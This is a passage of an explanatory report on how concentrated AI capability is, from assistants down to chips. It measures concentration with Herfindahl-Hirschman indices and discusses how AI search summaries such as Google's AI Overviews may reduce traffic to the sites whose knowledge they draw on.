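# The concentration of AI capability and its effects on public knowledge

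## What is being asked, and which terms does it need?

AI assistants are conversational programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions in ordinary prose. Search engines now give similar answers. In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, machine-written summaries at the top of some results pages. In March 2025 it added AI Mode, which opens in a separate window and gives a longer reply. Google counted more than two billion monthly users of AI Overviews by mid-2025, according to The Straits Times' *Google boosts news and link visibility in AI mode* (2026).

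Economists and competition authorities study how few firms hold AI capability. This is the ability to build and run the most capable AI systems, and it includes the chips, data, staff and users needed to do so. Other researchers study what happens to public information when people get answers from such systems. Some writers on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, connect the two subjects and ask whether present changes could lead to a loss on that scale.

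### One search and the people behind it

Suppose a person types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, a query Google uses as an example in its guide for website owners. An AI Overview appears. The person learns from it which herbicide to buy and closes the browser without opening a source.

The text was probably short. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined searches from March 2025. The median summary was 67 words long, and 88% of summaries cited three or more sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that in April 2025 a desktop page highlighted at most three sources, while a phone might display none until the user pressed "Show more". Google has since announced that it will move links higher.

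Pew found that the sites cited most often were Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, which all depend on material their users supply. For the lawn, plausible sources would be a public university's horticulture page, a gardening magazine, and a Reddit thread in which amateurs argue about clover. The amateurs would have written for free, while taxpayers paid for the university's page and advertisers paid for the magazine's. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found display advertisements on at least half of the pages that Overviews cited.

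Google's software, not any of these people, composed the paragraph that the person read. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction over an Overview that had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court held Google directly liable. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court treated the Overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. Google replied that people can dig deeper and verify. The order is interim and comes from a regional court, so it does not settle the law on who counts as the author of an Overview.

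If the person is signed in and has left the relevant setting on, Google also saves the query, the results viewed, any replies in AI Mode and the advertisements clicked, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. Google may use this history to train its generative models, and human reviewers may read parts of it. The company detaches training data from the user's account and keeps it for up to four years. With the setting off, it still collects some data that it does not tie to an account. The university, the magazine and the forum receive no visit, and can learn about the search only from the performance reports that Google offers to site owners.

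Such a record has uses beyond advertising. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) presents *SearchLog26*, a research dataset drawn from an unnamed company's search engine. The dataset pairs each query with the overview shown, the ranked results, the user's behaviour and the user's own satisfaction score. A firm with many such records can study which answers please people, which a gardening magazine cannot do for readers who never visit its site.

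The person with the weeds may not have lost anything. Search engineers use the term "good abandonment" for when someone leaves a results page without clicking because the page already met their need. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a change to a ranking model after which click measures improved while predicted good abandonment fell. The paper acknowledges that this prediction does not measure satisfaction directly, but neither do clicks. The person may be better served while the people who wrote the sources are worse off, so any account of public knowledge has to consider both.

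### How the answer comes about

A language model is a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by running huge quantities of text through it and adjusting the parameters so that it becomes better at predicting what comes next. As a result, the parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world, which users can draw out by asking questions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this information parametric knowledge.

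When an assistant answers from training alone, it looks nothing up. Its advice on weeds, for example, reflects patterns across many gardening pages, and there is ordinarily no way to trace a given sentence back to the page that shaped it. Its parameters also can't contain information about events after training ended. The Indian Express gives the example of a soccer player's World Cup statistics, which a model can't provide from training that stopped before the tournament.

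Retrieval gets round this. For the lawn query, the process that Google describes runs roughly as follows:

1. The model generates a set of related searches, which Google calls a query fan-out. Its examples are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn".
2. Google's ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, the company's stored catalogue of the web.
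3. The model composes a reply using information from those pages.
4. The results page displays the reply with links to pages that support it.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google's *How AI Overviews in Search Work*, an internal explainer that became an exhibit in the American antitrust case against the company, describes a customised version of its Gemini model working with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Xu and colleagues likewise consider AI Overviews closer to retrieval than to a chatbot answering from memory. They write that the design is meant to let readers trace every claim to a page. Whether readers can do this needs to be measured, because a model may retrieve a good page and still misstate it or leave out the important part.

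AI Mode works in a similar way. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different replies and links. Google shows an Overview only when its systems judge that it adds to the ordinary results. Assistants such as ChatGPT can search the web for one question and answer the next from their parameters.

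People who write the sources may gain readers from retrieval, because it leaves a link that somebody might follow, but an answer from training usually leaves none. The same page can be used both ways, since Google tells site owners that its search models use public pages to learn patterns as well as to ground particular replies.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Its developer cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy, and cannot easily withdraw it. But the copy does not come with a search index, and running it still requires suitable chips.

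### The layers of supply

The summary about weeds depends on a long supply chain. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements who work on AI markets, divide the chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications.

Hardware mainly means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models. Cloud companies put those chips into data centres and rent out access to them. Training data is the text, images and other material that models learn from, including the horticulture page and the clover thread. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as Gemini, that many products can be built on. Applications are what the public sees, including assistants and search pages.

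A single firm may occupy several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini and owns the search page where the Overview appears. A small company might offer an assistant under its own name while renting the model and the computing from others. Counting assistant brands can therefore give a misleading idea of how many independent suppliers are behind them.

Gambacorta and Shreeti name several economic forces that shape these markets. Fixed costs are high because a developer spends heavily on a frontier model before anyone uses it. This creates economies of scale, since a firm with more users can spread that cost over more answers. Network effects make a service more valuable or better as more people use it. The technology also changes quickly, which can favour firms able to keep reinvesting but can also let a newcomer overtake them. These forces are reasons to expect few suppliers,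 but they don't prove that there are few or that the same few will last.

### Why knowledge can spread freely and still run short

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning its maker cannot readily keep others from benefiting. Knowledge nearly meets both conditions. Stiglitz begins *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* with Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a flame, which can light another person's candle without growing dimmer. Instructions for killing dandelions, for example, are just as good after a million people have read them.

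The same properties make knowledge hard to fund. Archibugi and Filippetti, in *Knowledge as Global Public Good*, observe that those who generate knowledge seldom manage to keep it for their private benefit. A magazine can put its article behind a paywall, but it can hardly charge the neighbours whom a subscriber tells when to spray. Societies support the production of knowledge in other ways, including taxes, donations, copyright and academic reputation. The open web relied heavily on advertising. A publisher could not charge for a fact, but it could sell the attention of people who came to its page to find it. If readers get the fact from a summary without visiting the page, the publisher cannot sell their attention.

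A good summary is also useful because it makes knowledge easier to assimilate. *Knowledge as a public good and knowledge as a commodity* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that assimilating knowledge is the biggest cost in passing it on, greater than producing or distributing it. Three long pages about herbicides, for example, are free to read but tedious to digest.

Some scholars prefer to call knowledge a commons, a resource that a community shares and looks after. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom is known for studying commons such as fisheries and water supplies, where each user takes from a stock that overuse ruins. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, finds the analogy apt but insists on a fundamental difference. Sustaining the Knowledge Commons' *Open access versus the commons* points out that Ostrom drew her lessons from limited physical resources, and that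 nobody knows how far they carry over to digital material that people can reuse without limit.

The risk to the knowledge itself is therefore neglect rather than overuse. Levine, a contributor to the book on knowledge commons that Ostrom edited with Charlotte Hess, reports that the two editors divide such a commons into ideas, artifacts (articles, maps, databases, web pages) and facilities (libraries, universities, laboratories, computers). Reading does not wear out an idea, but a web page becomes outdated when a regulator bans the herbicide it recommends and nobody edits it, and a laboratory closes when its funding stops. If contributions ceased, everything already written would remain, but it would become less accurate each year and would not cover new questions.

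### Three claims

The argument that joins market structure to public knowledge, and public knowledge to long-run danger, contains three claims.

- AI capability is concentrated. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or resource, and economists measure it with market shares and indices built from them.
- AI is changing shared public knowledge, meaning information that anyone can find, check and build on, and that many people hold in common. The change might affect how much people produce, who pays for it, how varied it is or how reliable it is.
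- These changes are the start of something larger. In the strongest version they contribute to an accumulative existential risk, in which smaller harms add up and interact until recovery fails, as opposed to a decisive risk from one overwhelming event.

The earlier of these three claims do not guarantee the later ones. A few firms could dominate the supply of AI without changing public knowledge much, and AI could transform public knowledge in a market with many competitors. Even if both claims were true, the damage could be moderate, or societies could notice and repair it.

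The three claims also need different evidence. Figures for chips, revenue and users are evidence about concentration. For effects on knowledge, it is useful to compare people or websites exposed to AI answers with similar ones that are not. The third claim concerns a long-run outcome that no one can observe yet, so it has to rest on the mechanism that supposedly leads there and on whether the early steps have occurred.

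There is reason to take the subject seriously even before any of this evidence is in. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or training to check every subject personally, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, from scientists to journalists. They argue that language models are becoming part of this chain of testimony and already shape the shared knowledge environment. They all work at Google, so they see the technology up close, but their employer has a stake in how people judge it.

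### Would a hundred suppliers make a difference?

Complaints about AI and knowledge often mix the effects of people using AI answers at all with the effects of only a few firms supplying them. An opinion article in CircleID, for example, objects both that an assistant gives readers one ready-made answer where they used to compare sources, and that very few parties hold the controls. Breaking up the suppliers would address the concern about control but do little about the ready-made answer, which each successor firm could still provide.

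A thought experiment helps to separate them. Imagine that a hundred firms of similar size supplied the same service. Would the effect remain?

The gardening magazine loses a visit whether the summary that satisfied its reader came from one dominant company or from the smallest of a hundred, so the loss is an effect of AI use as such. The magazine's weak bargaining position, by contrast, comes from having few suppliers. A publisher that refuses to deal with one of a hundred equal firms gives up about a hundredth of the audience those firms can send, while refusing a firm that handles most searches could be ruinous. Concentration also affects who holds the record of questions, since none of a hundred equal firms would hold most of it.

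Errors are an intermediate case. Any of the hundred systems might recommend a herbicide that kills the grass. But if the systems erred independently, each mistake would reach a small share of gardeners, and a neighbour with a different assistant might catch it.

A hundred firms could all rent the same model, or train their own models on much the same text, and then they might repeat the same mistake. Researchers call this monoculture, in which many people rely on the same or similar systems and so share their errors and omissions. The thought experiment therefore has to specify the layer of supply at which the hundred firms are independent, since a hundred brands built on three models would not meet the condition.

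The number of suppliers can also affect how much people use AI. Xu and colleagues stress that users choose to open a chatbot, whereas AI Overviews appear on the search page by default. A company that already had billions of search users could show them AI answers almost at once, while a hundred small firms would probably have taken longer. Concentration may therefore explain at least the speed of some apparent effects of AI use.

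More suppliers may not always be better for the commons. A dominant search company that needs fresh pages has some reason to keep the people who write them in business, because it would bear much of the loss if they stopped. One firm among a hundred would bear only a small share of that loss and could hope that the other ninety-nine would support the writers. According to The Indian Express, Google professes an unusually strong interest in the health of the web. Google may not act on that interest, but the incentive is real, and competition could weaken it.

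## How concentrated is AI capability, and is it becoming more so?

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. If the first firm has a share of s₁ percent, the second s₂ percent and so on, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has a 100% share, so it scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring makes the biggest firms count for more. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

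Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the index. A market that scores 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms, even if it also has many small suppliers.

The web analytics company Similarweb estimates visits to the websites of the main AI assistants. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a compilation of those estimates by the marketing agency Momentic, gives the shares below. The squares are calculated from those shares.

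| Assistant | Share, Feb 2025 | Squared | Share, Oct 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5% | 5,852 | 56.6% | 3,204 |
| Gemini | 5.6% | 31 | 24.7% | 610 |
| Claude | 1.4% | 2 | 11.7% | 137 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 146 | 3.5% | 12 |
| Grok | 1.0% | 1 | 1.9% | 4 |
| Perplexity | 2.2% | 5 | 0.8% | 1 |
| Copilot | 1.3% | 2 | 0.7% | 0 |
| HHI (rounded) | | 6,040 | | 3,970 |
| Equal firms | | 1.7 | | 2.5 |

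ChatGPT accounts for about four-fifths of the October total, so the index mostly follows ChatGPT's share of visits. The index rose to about 6,350 in May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79% of visits, and fell to about 3,840 by April 2026 as Gemini and Claude grew. It has since risen slightly to 3,970. Visits to these seven assistants are much less concentrated than in early 2025, but the decline has stopped, at least for now. In the United States, where ChatGPT has 62.9% of visits, the October index is about 4,460.

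### What web visits miss

Counts of website visits leave out phone apps. In Momentic's breakdown of American users in May 2026, apps accounted for 38% of ChatGPT's users, 31% of Gemini's and 60% of Perplexity's. The website counts also exclude Meta AI, which people reach inside Meta's own apps, and large Chinese assistants such as Doubao and Qwen. They leave out people who use Gemini through Android or Copilot through Windows.

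If the assistants missing from Similarweb's data received a quarter of all visits, including their own, every share in the table would shrink by a quarter. The HHI would drop to about 2,230 if many tiny suppliers split the missing visits, or to about 2,860 if one company had them all. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. To bring the index below that level, the missing assistants would need roughly a third of all visits, split among many tiny suppliers.

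The index also depends on whether it counts visits or visitors. ChatGPT's visitors come back more often than Gemini's, about 12 times a month against 8.4, so counting visitors gives a lower index of about 3,380 for September 2026. Someone who uses two assistants counts twice in that figure.

Another tracker, Statcounter, put ChatGPT's share at 80.48% in September 2026 and 51.58% in October. Statcounter collects data through code on member websites, and Momentic suggests that it is measuring how often each assistant sends people to other sites. If so, its figures would be more useful to the gardening magazine than Similarweb's, because the magazine needs to know which assistants send it readers. But ChatGPT's share fell 29 points in one month, so the series is a poor basis for conclusions.

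For public knowledge, the most serious omission from counts of web visits to assistants is Google Search. Gemini's count excludes AI Overviews, which has more than two billion monthly users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes a news report that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, a label for firms whose position is substantial and entrenched. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results. Web visits to assistants therefore measure the more competitive part of the market for answering questions.

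### From the assistant down to the chip

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rates each step in the AI supply chain on the HHI scale, from refining minerals for chips to using finished models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates the HHI for the market in which developers sell access to their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips and models, estimates who owns the world's AI computing power, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who uses it.

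| Layer | What the figure counts | Concentration | Equal firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | Web visits to seven assistants, Oct 2026 | HHI 3,970 | 2.5 | Calculated from Momentic |
| Models | Usage on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | HHI about 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Models | Estimated market shares, early 2026 | HHI 2,086 | 4.8 | Du |
| Cloud | Revenue from cloud infrastructure, 2025 | HHI 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
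| Computing power, by owner | Five largest owners, end of 2025 | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | n/a | Epoch AI |
| Computing power, by user | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 20–30% together | n/a | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | Makers' shares, 2025 | HHI 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | Makers' shares, 2025 | HHI 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market has the maximum score of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

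Akimitsu concludes from figures like these that concentration is modest near the user and severe near the raw materials, and that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the chain. The claim about public debate depends heavily on using OpenRouter to represent the model market. OpenRouter lets software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using its data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* but decided against it, because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures over-represent models that are hard to get elsewhere.

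Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, yet DeepSeek, the only Chinese assistant among the seven in Similarweb's data, had 3.5% of web visits. Developers who use OpenRouter can compare prices and switch models freely, while most people go straight to an assistant they have heard of. If Akimitsu had used web visits, the consumer end of the chain would have scored nearly as high as memory chips.

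Akimitsu's argument about the kind of danger that upstream monopolies pose is stronger. A rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a mineral makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1% to the chip's cost, which nobody using an assistant would notice, but losing the mineral would stop production. China refines about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Control over such a material can limit how much AI there is, but it gives the holder little influence over what an assistant tells people.

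### One score, two verdicts

Du finds that the HHI of the model market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the market "moderately concentrated". That label follows the American competition agencies' 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, equivalent to four equal firms. In 2023 the agencies lowered the threshold to 1,800, or about five and a half equal firms. By the current guidelines the market is still highly concentrated, though much less so than three years earlier.

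Du argues that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to hurry. The downward trend partly supports this. OpenAI's estimated share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in eighteen months. But the four largest firms still held 81%, and Du had no data on sales volume, so the shares are proxies. A difference of a few hundred points in either direction is too uncertain to rely on.

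The thresholds are a screening tool for mergers. If Gemini and Claude came under one owner, the October index for assistants would rise by 2 × 24.7 × 11.7, or about 578 points, which would attract attention in an already concentrated market. A high score does not prove that any firm is behaving badly. Akimitsu reports the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since a firm may be winning customers because it is efficient.

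Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry, one to academia alone and five to collaborations between universities and companies. The report uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI selects by hand. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44% of the total.

Akimitsu's index for organisations releasing frontier models is only about 490, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares of releases. Counting releases gives a model that hardly anybody uses the same weight as one behind ChatGPT, so the index reflects who can build models more than whose answers people read. The near-absence of universities may matter in its own right, because they publish research but apparently can seldom build the kind of system that now summarises it for the public.

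### Who owns the computers and who uses them

The five firms in Epoch AI's ownership estimate are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch converts each type of AI chip they own into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on rated speed, then adds up the results. The conversion is imperfect because chips with the same rated speed may perform differently in practice. The data also do not cover every owner. In another summary, Epoch puts the five firms' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show a small rise over roughly two years.

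Google owns about a quarter of the total, largely because it designs its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rent abroad. Epoch estimates Meta's share at roughly 10%. If the other three American firms split the remaining 36% equally, the five would contribute about 1,160 points to an HHI of ownership. An uneven split would raise that somewhat, but probably not above 1,800. Ownership of computing power is therefore concentrated in a few companies, but it is not close to a monopoly.

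The companies that own AI computing are often not the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing from cloud companies, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. With the frontier model divisions of Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, the systems that rank posts and advertisements, and work in fields such as biology. Epoch warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data, partly because it had to guess how long new chips sit idle between sale and installation.

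The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is likely to grow. OpenAI's computing power increased about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and such rates continued, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% in five.

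This extrapolation is not a forecast, since it extends one or two years' growth for another five. Epoch AI expects the two firms' growth to slow towards that of chip production as they use up the available chips, unless production speeds up enormously. Still, Epoch's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Why the market favours large suppliers

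The simplest force toward concentration is the cost of training. Du puts the training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at $340 million. That is $34 per user if spread over ten million users, and 34 cents if spread over a billion. A firm with more users can charge less for the same model, or spend the difference on a better one.

Du also looks for evidence of this in prices. Across 18 models, each extra 1% in training cost was associated with a price about 0.43% higher, which Du takes to mean that developers spread the cost over many customers rather than passing it on in full. The sample is tiny, and the estimate drops to 0.13% in a version with 12 models that accounts for differences between vendors. Whatever the true figure, a developer with more customers has a lower cost per customer for the same training run, and this advantage grows as costs rise. Anthropic spent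 $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

There are also economies of scope, which arise when one firm can make several products together more cheaply than separate firms could make each. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business and the other half to its model developers and internal systems, such as those that recommend videos. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggested that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommending content. If demand for one of these services disappoints, such companies can use the chips for another, while a start-up that sells only an assistant has to cover the full cost of its chips from that one product.

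The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra find that economies of scale and scope in computing, data and skilled staff tend to push the market for foundation models towards concentration, according to Akimitsu, who considers their work the most rigorous of its kind. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly treated computing as a barrier to entry in its 2023 review of foundation models. Over the past three years, however, the estimates for assistants and models have mostly moved towards lower concentration, so other forces must have been stronger than these cost pressures for the time being.

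Data from users may give the leader a further advantage. Cen and colleagues describe feedback loops in which developers use data on how people use a product to improve the underlying model. The size of the benefit is hard to judge from outside because developers disclose less and less about how they train their models. ChatGPT had by far the most visits throughout 2025 and must have collected the most conversations, but it still lost about 25 percentage points of share. Either the extra data helped less than people assume or rivals had other advantages that outweighed it.

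Google's control over distribution may help explain the rise in Gemini's share from 5.6% in February 2025 to a peak of 28.6% in June 2026. Google can offer Gemini through Android, its own app and its office software, and Momentic notes that some of Gemini's web visits come from other Google pages. It is unclear how much of the growth came from distribution and how much from better models.

Microsoft's experience suggests that sending people to an assistant by default doesn't ensure that they use it. American visits to Copilot's website roughly doubled between February and spring 2026, but in about two-thirds of those visits the person left after a single page. Momentic infers that Microsoft was probably sending people there from another of its products, and visits later fell.

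### Landlords and tenants

Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers make it harder to count independent suppliers. The US Federal Trade Commission published a study of these partnerships in 2025 that, according to Akimitsu, examines how they affect access to inputs such as computing power. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and also rents chips to it. Google rents chips to Anthropic too, though its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

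These arrangements can both harm and help competition. A cloud provider that competes with a developer it supplies could raise its prices, or keep the best chips for itself during a shortage. But Anthropic could hardly have built its own data centres quickly enough to challenge OpenAI, so without the cloud firms there might have been one fewer serious assistant. Developers have also been adding providers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in early 2026, and Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another direct rival, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

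Cen and colleagues tried to map this whole web of dependence. They collected more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations described in them. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. The most connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of all ties between companies.

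The study's claim that concentration is rising over time is less secure. It rests on three measures that all trend upwards. Two of them, the Gini coefficient (a general measure of inequality) and the share of ties held by the most connected tenth of members, rise with concentration. The third is the reciprocal of the HHI, which gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms and rises when the network becomes less concentrated. All three can rise together when many small companies join the edge of a network, because inequality goes up as more members have few ties, while the largest members' shares go down. The data also count reported ties, so a minor partnership counts the same as a contract worth billions. The study is useful for seeing who depends on whom, but it can't establish whether the market is becoming more concentrated.

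### What has let rivals in

Open-weight models limit what leading developers can charge, as long as the gap in quality is small. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity skills that closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag probably differs by skill.

The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while three leading closed models from roughly the same period scored between 93.6% and 94.3%, according to figures that Momentic collects. Several newer closed models have no published score on that test, so the current gap may be wider. A model half a year behind the frontier may be good enough for everyday questions, such as how to care for a lawn, but the lag matters more in work where customers will pay for the best model.

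Longpre and colleagues studied who supplies open-weight models by analyzing 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as downloads shifted to models from individuals, online communities and Chinese companies. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese ones received 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%.

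Much of this variety comes from models that share the same base models. The same study describes new intermediaries who compress or adapt other developers' models and upload the results, and it warns that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models may be the start of a new consolidation. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, because a single download may serve one hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

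The price of using AI models has fallen rapidly. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Du reports that GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far better model, cost 10 cents in February 2025, one six-hundredth as much. Du's statistical test finds a break in the trend in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents and OpenAI released a cheaper version of its best model. This timing suggests that competition sped up the fall in prices, although most of the underlying reduction in cost came from more efficient software, which even a monopolist would have had some reason to adopt.

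By contrast, Du finds no steady decline in the prices of the most advanced models. In late 2026, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, five times the price of its middle model. Low prices may also eventually increase concentration. They help small firms that build products on other companies' models, but a developer will find it harder to recover the cost of training its own model when a rival sells similar answers for almost nothing.

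DeepSeek is also the best-known case of catching up cheaply. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, about one sixty-third of GPT-4.5's. DeepSeek paid about the same per calculation, so the saving came from needing fewer calculations. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design that other developers studied. Early in 2025, DeepSeek offered R1, a model that works through problems step by step, for 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its equivalent.

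Du infers that the high price reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell at 55 cents if such reasoning were inherently expensive. That inference seems too quick, because a newcomer may sell at a loss to win customers, and the cost of a successful training run leaves out the salaries and failed experiments that came before it. But the episode shows that a large lead in spending does not guarantee a lasting lead in the market.

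Switching assistants is also easy, since a person can ask the same question on another website. Perplexity lost 60% of its visits in the year to October 2026, and Claude's visits more than doubled in March 2026. ChatGPT's monthly visits fell only slightly, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later. It lost share mainly because its rivals grew, either by attracting new users or by becoming a second assistant for people who already had one. Switching may become harder if assistants come to hold years of a person's files and conversations, and recent changes in share would then be a poor guide to future ones.

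### The layers that matter for public knowledge

Ownership of computing power is slowly becoming more concentrated, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be using a growing share of it. The supply of advanced packaging and chip-printing machines is already almost as concentrated as it can be. Visits to AI assistants have stopped spreading out across firms, and are still as concentrated as if only two and a half firms split them equally. Most of the evidence on models suggests that competition is increasing, though from a very concentrated start.

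Assistants and search pages affect public knowledge most directly. The company that runs them decides which sources an answer draws on and whether the reader sees a link, and it keeps the record of what people asked. Publishers have to deal with these companies whether or not eight or nine firms sell models to programmers on OpenRouter.

Different brands of assistant may rely on the same model and so share its errors. Copilot uses models from OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own, and Perplexity sends questions to models that other firms built. The owners of computing power have an indirect influence, since a newcomer who wanted to offer a different kind of assistant to a billion people would probably have to rent from one of them.

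Calculating an HHI for each market also doesn't show when one firm operates in several. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and receives about a quarter of visits to the seven assistants, and neither figure looks alarming alone. But Google also runs the search page where Overviews appear and rents chips to Anthropic, which makes Claude. If a reader stops using Google's summaries and asks Claude about the weeds instead, some of what Anthropic spends on answering may still go to Google.

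## Do AI answers take readers away from the sites they draw on?

More people see AI answers on a search page than in an assistant. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Forty-nine percent said they use assistants, and 42% said they use them to search for information.

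The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found a similar gap across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. In the week before the survey, 54% of people had seen an AI-written search answer, but 34% had used an AI tool themselves. In France, where Google had apparently not yet launched AI Overviews, 29% had seen one. How many people see AI answers seems to depend a good deal on whether search engines show them by default.

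Assistants are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people globally use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Among the youngest adults, 17% use assistants this way, compared with 5% of the oldest. Press Gazette reports no rise in the UK or the US.

Such figures depend on how the question is worded. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people ever use chatbots to get news, and 13% of adults said yes. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that in an earlier survey, 25% said they got news that way at least rarely. Use probably didn't halve between the two surveys. People who would pick "rarely" from a list may answer no to a yes-or-no question.

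Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a Pew poll in which 28% of Americans said they turn first to a search engine when news breaks, and 1% to an AI assistant. For now, websites therefore have the most to lose from AI answers on the search page, which in most countries means Google's.

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview vary widely. Pew found one on 18% of searches in March 2025. An American sample from early 2026 had them on about 42%, and another recent study, which used a curated set of queries, found them on 67%. Overviews have very likely become more common, but the three figures come from different sets of searches, so the exact growth rate is unknown. News sites have some protection, because Google withholds Overviews from many searches about breaking stories and shows links to original reporting instead.

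### An experiment that hid the summaries

An AI summary could draw readers away from its sources by answering their question, or bring readers to those sources through its links. Comparing searches with and without summaries doesn't reliably show which happens, because Google chooses which searches get one, and those searches might have led to fewer clicks anyway. For example, someone who asks how many feet are in a mile might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

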